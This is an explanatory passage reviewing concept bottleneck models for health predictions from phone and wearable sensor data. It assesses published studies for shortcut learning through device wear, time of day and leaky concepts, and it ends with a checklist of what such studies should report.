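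The same researchers also used a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to identify spurious verbal concepts. The prompt defined a concept as spurious if it was not a physical attribute of the object and might be correlated with the label only because of bias in the dataset. The model marked more concepts than the students did on average. With its choices, CBDebug reached a worst-group accuracy of 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift, about the same as with the students' choices. In the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy for hair colour rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On skin lesions, the AUC rose from 0.39 to 0.58, still not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

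A current model would presumably apply the definition more consistently than GPT-3.5-turbo. But the people who wrote the prompt had already made the main decision, because a good model should reject "phone carried" if the prompt is about measuring activity and might keep it if the prompt is about flagging withdrawal.

Language models may be more useful for suggesting confounders that tests can then check. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in text, such as a particular word, as short programs. They used statistical tests to select the patterns associated with a label, then rewrote examples without the pattern to see whether the classifier's prediction changed. The odds of one label were 10 times higher when its associated pattern was present, but neither of the two classifiers they tested relied on that pattern.

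On a dataset of toxic comments, worst-group accuracy was 59.0% before repair, 65.1% after repair with the language model's unchecked suggestions, and 71.8% after repair with the patterns that had passed both tests. But with a different repair method, a simple list of words did better than the checked patterns (69.3% against 66.0%). On film reviews, the classifier relied on none of the suggested patterns that the researchers could check, and a repair based on the suggestions hardly changed its accuracy. A clinic should confirm that its model uses a concept before trying to remove the concept's influence.

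### Leaving the correction to the doctor

The clinic might prefer to keep the model and let doctors correct its concepts case by case. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of use with 705 participants in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* One group sorted emails into fraudulent and legitimate, and the other told two species of sparrow apart. Participants got no help, saw the model's answer, or saw its answer with six concepts. Some of those who saw the concepts could also change them. The model was right on eight of each participant's ten items.

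| Help | Emails: correct | Sparrows: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the concepts gave participants no significant overall advantage over seeing only the model's answer. When the model misclassified an email, however, participants who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. Participants who could change concepts mostly changed wrong ones, but about a third never changed any. In the sparrow task, those who made at least one change were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than those who saw only the answer, though those who made changes may simply have been more motivated.

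Bogani and colleagues conclude that the benefits depend on a task that users find difficult, concepts that are easy to identify, and users who actively engage with the model. The clinic would probably meet the first condition but not the second. Participants could check a sparrow's chest in the photograph, and the researchers had picked pictures in which every concept was visible. A doctor looking at yesterday's phone data can't see whether the patient went for a walk. The doctor could ask the patient, but the answer would then be more useful than the model's output.

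## Judging published models for phone and wearable data

Researchers have built several concept-based models for sensor data, although *TRACE* (2026), a paper on a model for brain-tumour scans, still describes concept models for time-dependent data as an emerging direction. None of the phone and wearable studies discussed here uses a strict bottleneck to test whether predictions rely on the time of day or on whether people carry or wear the device. But some publish enough detail for an outsider to do part of the audit.

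### The Concept-Integrated Transformer

The published model closest to the clinic's is the Concept-Integrated Transformer, which Wang and colleagues built to predict mood from ring, watch and phone data. (A transformer is a neural network suited to sequences.) Wang's model takes seven days of daily measurements and returns a prediction and five concept scores between 0 and 1. The concepts are "sleep quantity and quality", "daytime activity volume", "activity regularity and adherence", "cardiac regulation and stress" and "context and environment". A high score means that the person's week was unusual on that concept compared with the previous 28 days.

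The concept labels come from a language model, GPT-4.1-mini. It gets a table of averages, trends, missing-data rates and departures from the person's baseline, but not the mood label. It scores each concept and must cite two to four table entries as evidence. If there is too little evidence, it returns no score and training skips that label.

The first dataset, AFFECT, covers 21 undergraduates in 2020. The model predicts whether a student's negative feelings on a given day were above that student's own median. The second covers 28 students who filled in a weekly depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9. The model predicts whether they scored above 4.

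| Model | AFFECT: F1 | AFFECT: AUC | PHQ-9: F1 | PHQ-9: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-Integrated Transformer | 0.756 | 0.883 | 0.765 | 0.831 |
| Same network without concepts | 0.739 | 0.875 | 0.758 | 0.813 |
| Concept outputs present but not trained | 0.741 | 0.864 | 0.722 | 0.819 |
| Concept labels from outlier detection | 0.721 | 0.830 | 0.765 | 0.847 |

The gains over the network without concepts are small. Judging by the published precision and recall, the model found 26 of the 31 weeks with raised PHQ-9 scores in the test data, with 11 false alarms, and the network without concepts found 25, with 10 false alarms. On AFFECT, the model found 130 of 144 bad days, compared with 112 for the network without concepts, but it raised 70 false alarms instead of 47. Lowering the other network's cut-off might have had much the same effect. On the PHQ-9 data, a simple statistical method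 for spotting unusual weeks did as well as the language model's labels, so the extra training task may matter more than what the labels mean.

### What its concept scores can explain

The prediction and the concept scores come from two parallel output layers, so overwriting a concept score would not change the prediction. Wang and colleagues plot the predicted probability against each score and treat the pattern as an explanation of the model's behaviour, but the plots only show that the two outputs vary together.

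In their example of a single prediction, the model gave one student's week a probability of 1.000 for high negative affect. The highest concept scores were 0.73 for activity volume and 0.71 each for sleep and activity regularity. Across the test data, however, higher scores for activity regularity go with lower predicted risk. The scores don't show whether this concept raised or lowered the student's prediction, which an auditor could read off in a CBM with a linear label predictor. The model could also have been responding to the calendar, since its inputs include the month, day and weekday, and the week ended on 27 November 2020, the day after Thanksgiving in the United States.

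The supplement lists the features behind each concept. In AFFECT, "activity regularity and adherence" combines inactivity alerts with scores for moving every hour, training and meeting daily targets. "Adherence" therefore means keeping to activity goals, not wearing the device. Wear could still affect these scores, since a ring can't record hourly movement when it isn't worn. In the PHQ-9 data, the same concept name covers different features, such as time at home, places visited and distance travelled.

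The bigger problem is with "daytime activity volume". In the PHQ-9 data, its features include the minutes when the student was not wearing the ring, and the language model is prompted to count this time as part of the concept. A student who left the ring in a drawer for several days could therefore get a high score for unusual activity, however much they walked. The concept is a confounded proxy by design, because a concept predictor that learned these labels correctly would learn to use non-wear time. Non-wear time could also help predict depression, because people with depression tend to wear their devices less.

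Missing data can affect the labels too. Under the PHQ-9 prompt, the language model should withhold a score when too much data is missing, but it may also treat missingness as a sign of abnormality when the student has no baseline, and may cite missing-data rates as evidence. Once trained, the network returns five scores for every week, including weeks for which the language model would not have given any.

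AFFECT has no separate concept for time. Its "context and environment" concept combines the weekday and hour with air pressure, changes of location and types of activity. The prompt sensibly instructs the language model to treat calendar variables as background, but this affects only the concept labels. The layer that predicts mood still receives the calendar information, so the model could rely heavily on the weekday while its context score hardly changed.

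Participants' identities are another possible shortcut. Wang and colleagues train on each student's earlier weeks and test on the later ones, so every student in the test data is also in the training data. This probably matters less in AFFECT, because the labels are relative to each student's own median. But the PHQ-9 labels use the same cut-off for everyone, and a student who scored above 4 for most of the term will probably do so again.

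Anyone with the two datasets could run several checks without collecting more data. The simplest is to train a label predictor on the five concept scores alone and see how much accuracy remains. Another is to train a model on only ring wear, missing-data rates and the calendar. The personal baseline would show how much the identities contribute. Checking the concept scores is harder because nobody has labelled the concepts independently. Wang and colleagues leave expert validation for future work.

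### A bottleneck for activity recognition

*X-CHAR* (Jeyakumar, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) describes a model whose predictions do pass only through concepts. It recognises complex activities, such as "unsanitary operations" by a nurse, from simple ones, such as cleaning the patient and then measuring blood glucose. The concept predictor gives a probability for each simple activity at each moment, and the label predictor uses only these probabilities. Training requires the order of the simple activities but not their start and end times, so it needs much less labelling.

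| Dataset | F1 with bottleneck | F1 without bottleneck | F1, parts trained separately | Concept accuracy with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing, motion sensor | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.927 | 89% |
| Opportunity, household tasks | 0.836 | 0.838 | 0.796 | 67% |
| Restaurant, sound | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.927 | 98% |

Jeyakumar and colleagues conclude that a model can be interpretable without losing accuracy. The Opportunity result calls for some caution, because the model got only 67% of the concepts right and still did about as well as the version without a bottleneck. The model also passes on soft scores, and its two parts are trained jointly, which are common conditions for leakage. Training the parts separately lowered F1 by 4 to 6 points. Leakage could explain some of that drop, but the separately trained version also recognised the concepts less accurately, so the comparison doesn't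 show whether leakage occurred.

The paper reports one relevant check, in which no two test recordings had the same explanation but different predictions. This is reassuring for the nursing data, where each activity has three or four steps. In Opportunity, which has 17 concepts such as "open drawer", two recordings may seldom produce the same sequence, so the check could hardly fail. It would be more informative to pass only the final sequence of concept names to the label predictor and see whether accuracy drops.

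The paper doesn't test for wear or time of day, and two of its datasets are poorly suited to testing for either because the researchers made the recordings by joining clips of simple activities in a prescribed order. Joining clips should break most links between the label and the circumstances of the original recordings, but it can also create new shortcuts. Every recording of someone making a sauce has four clips and every recording of someone making juice has three, so a model could often tell them apart by length alone. A baseline that used only length would be easy to run.

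### Concepts calculated by formula

In *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring*, Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026) include a strict bottleneck as a baseline for their own method. Software calculates the concepts, such as average heart rate and rising skin temperature, from the watch's signals, and a linear model then uses them to make the prediction. Because the concept calculation is not trained, it cannot learn a shortcut, although a loose watch would still distort the values.

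The bottleneck was much less accurate than a network that used the raw signals. In a test without motion data on 14 people who were either lying down or stepping, the bottleneck was right 81.1% of the time and the network 99.0%. For detecting epileptic seizures in 37 patients, the figures were 63.6% and 87.8%. A small network given simple statistics for each signal, such as the mean and the maximum, reached 95.4% on the first task and 82.6% on the second. Much of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from averaging the concepts over time and using a linear model, and a clinic could probably recover some of it without giving up named quantities.

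The bottleneck and the raw-signal network also seem to have relied on different things. In the test of lying down and stepping, rising skin temperature was the second most important concept for the bottleneck but had almost no importance for the network. The skin under a watch may warm up after someone puts it on. If the participants always lay down first, rising temperature could partly indicate how long they had worn the watch. This is a guess, but adding "minutes since the watch went on" as a nuisance concept would test it.

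Removing the most important concept changed 49.5% of the bottleneck's predictions, and removing the top two or three also changed 49.5%. Kuschel and colleagues interpret a flip rate near 50% as performance at chance. The identical figures suggest that the edited model put every recording in the same class, as the clinic's model did when the auditor deleted "phone carried" without retraining.

The design of the seizure test is worth copying. The researchers paired each seizure with a seizure-free recording of the same length from the same patient, so neither the patient's identity nor the recording's length could predict the label. Choosing the seizure-free recording from the same hour on another day would also control for the time of day.

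### Hospital time series

In hospital data, a test that nobody ordered is the closest equivalent to an unworn watch. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Summaries of Clinical Time-series with Concept Bottleneck Models*, learn concepts by grouping clinical features. Wang and colleagues give kidney function and general illness severity as examples.

An earlier paper, *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data* (2021), uses summaries such as the share of a patient's measurements above a critical threshold. The summaries leave out times when staff took no measurement, so values filled in by software can't distort them, but they still depend on when staff chose to measure. Agniel and colleagues found that the timing of a test often predicts survival better than its result does. The 2021 paper's logistic regression also receives the original clinical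 variables, so its predictions don't depend only on the summaries. An auditor could add "number of measurements" as a nuisance concept to either kind of model.

### An editable concept for the time of day

The nearest thing to the clinic's time-of-day test comes from forecasting electricity use. van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024), in *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, divide one layer of a forecasting network into three parts. They train one part to resemble the output of a simple linear forecaster and another to resemble the hour of the day. The third is free to learn anything. The training loss is

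(1 − α) × forecasting error + α × (1 − average similarity to the concepts),

with α = 0.3 in the main experiments. The similarity measure runs from 0 to 1.

The free part is a side channel, so this isn't a strict bottleneck. The later layers also receive the timestamps of the forecast period, which bypass the bottleneck.

To test the time concept, the researchers delayed the input timestamps by up to 23 hours and left the electricity data unchanged. They then restored the correct time only in the "hour" part. In one version of the network, this improved the forecasts for every delay and brought them close to their original accuracy, so most of the harm from the wrong time must have come through that part. In the other version, the same correction made the forecasts worse for small delays, even though its "hour" part resembled the true hour more closely (0.99 against 0.77). A concept score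 can therefore match its label almost perfectly without being the main way that information affects the prediction.

After shifting a patient's timestamps, the clinic could likewise set only the time concept back to its original value. If the prediction doesn't also return to its original value, the timestamps must be affecting it through something other than the time concept.

### Concepts found after training

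ConceptTime, the system from *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, first trains a network to forecast the next sensor reading. It then splits each recording where the forecast was badly wrong and sorts the segments into 8, 16 or 32 clusters. A small classifier predicts the label from the clusters alone, and people or software name the clusters afterwards.

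The ConceptTime paper describes its concepts as immune to leakage because the task labels play no part in forming them. That seems too strong, since the concept scores in Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment were also formed without task labels and still leaked. ConceptTime also passes on soft values for how well a segment fits each cluster, and these can contain more information than the cluster's name does.

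One cluster could well represent a phone lying on a desk, which would be useful to an auditor who had watch data to identify it. The evaluation covers accuracy, interpretability, transfer to new data and the model's ability to decline unfamiliar inputs. Declining unfamiliar inputs wouldn't expose the clinic's shortcut, because phones on desks are common in the clinic's training data. One of the main benchmarks, UCI-HAR, can't be used to test whether a model relies on the phone being carried, because every volunteer wore the phone at the waist.

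*FoGConcept* (Chi, Clapham and colleagues, 2026) looks for concepts inside a trained network. The network uses ankle-sensor data to detect freezing of gait, in which people with Parkinson's disease suddenly can't step despite trying. It reached an F1 of 94.2% on 23 people, each tested with a network that had not trained on their data. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the network's internal values into 2,048 features. They shifted the values in the direction of each feature and kept the features that changed the predicted probability by at least 0.10. From these they identified nine movement concepts, such as "shuffling steps" and "pivot turn". Three experts independently described the movements, and at least two agreed on eight of the nine.

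This is better evidence of what a model uses than the plots for the Concept-Integrated Transformer, because the researchers changed the features and measured the effect. Shifts of the same size in random directions had significantly smaller effects. But the prediction doesn't pass only through the nine concepts, and the method favours features that people can recognise as movements. A feature that responded to a loose strap would probably never get a name. When the researchers trained a deeper network on a second dataset, they also found a feature for deliberately standing still, which is easy to confuse with freezing but wasn't covered by any of the original nine concepts. An auditor would want to know how many influential features remained unnamed.

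Time of day could matter here, because time-of-day effects were reported in a 2024 contest on detecting freezing of gait. The detector has no clock and uses at most about five seconds of movement, so time of day could affect it only through how people move. The main dataset averages ten minutes of data per person, which is too little to test this.

### What a study should report

Wang and colleagues published their feature lists and prompts, so readers can see that ring wear counts as activity. A study that presents a concept-based model as a measure of behaviour should report at least the following.

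1. The features, rules or prompts that define each concept, and the source of its labels.
2. Every route from the sensor data to the prediction that bypasses the concepts, and the accuracy without those routes.
3. The accuracy of each behaviour concept with the device on and off the body, checked against a second source.
4. How well the behaviour scores predict wear, carrying and the hour, compared with how well the true concept values do.
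5. The accuracy of a model that uses only nuisance variables, and of one that always predicts each person's usual label.
6. How far the prediction moves when someone overwrites each nuisance concept, and when someone changes the sensor data instead.
7. Accuracy on new people, and on data in which the confounder no longer predicts the label, including the worst group.
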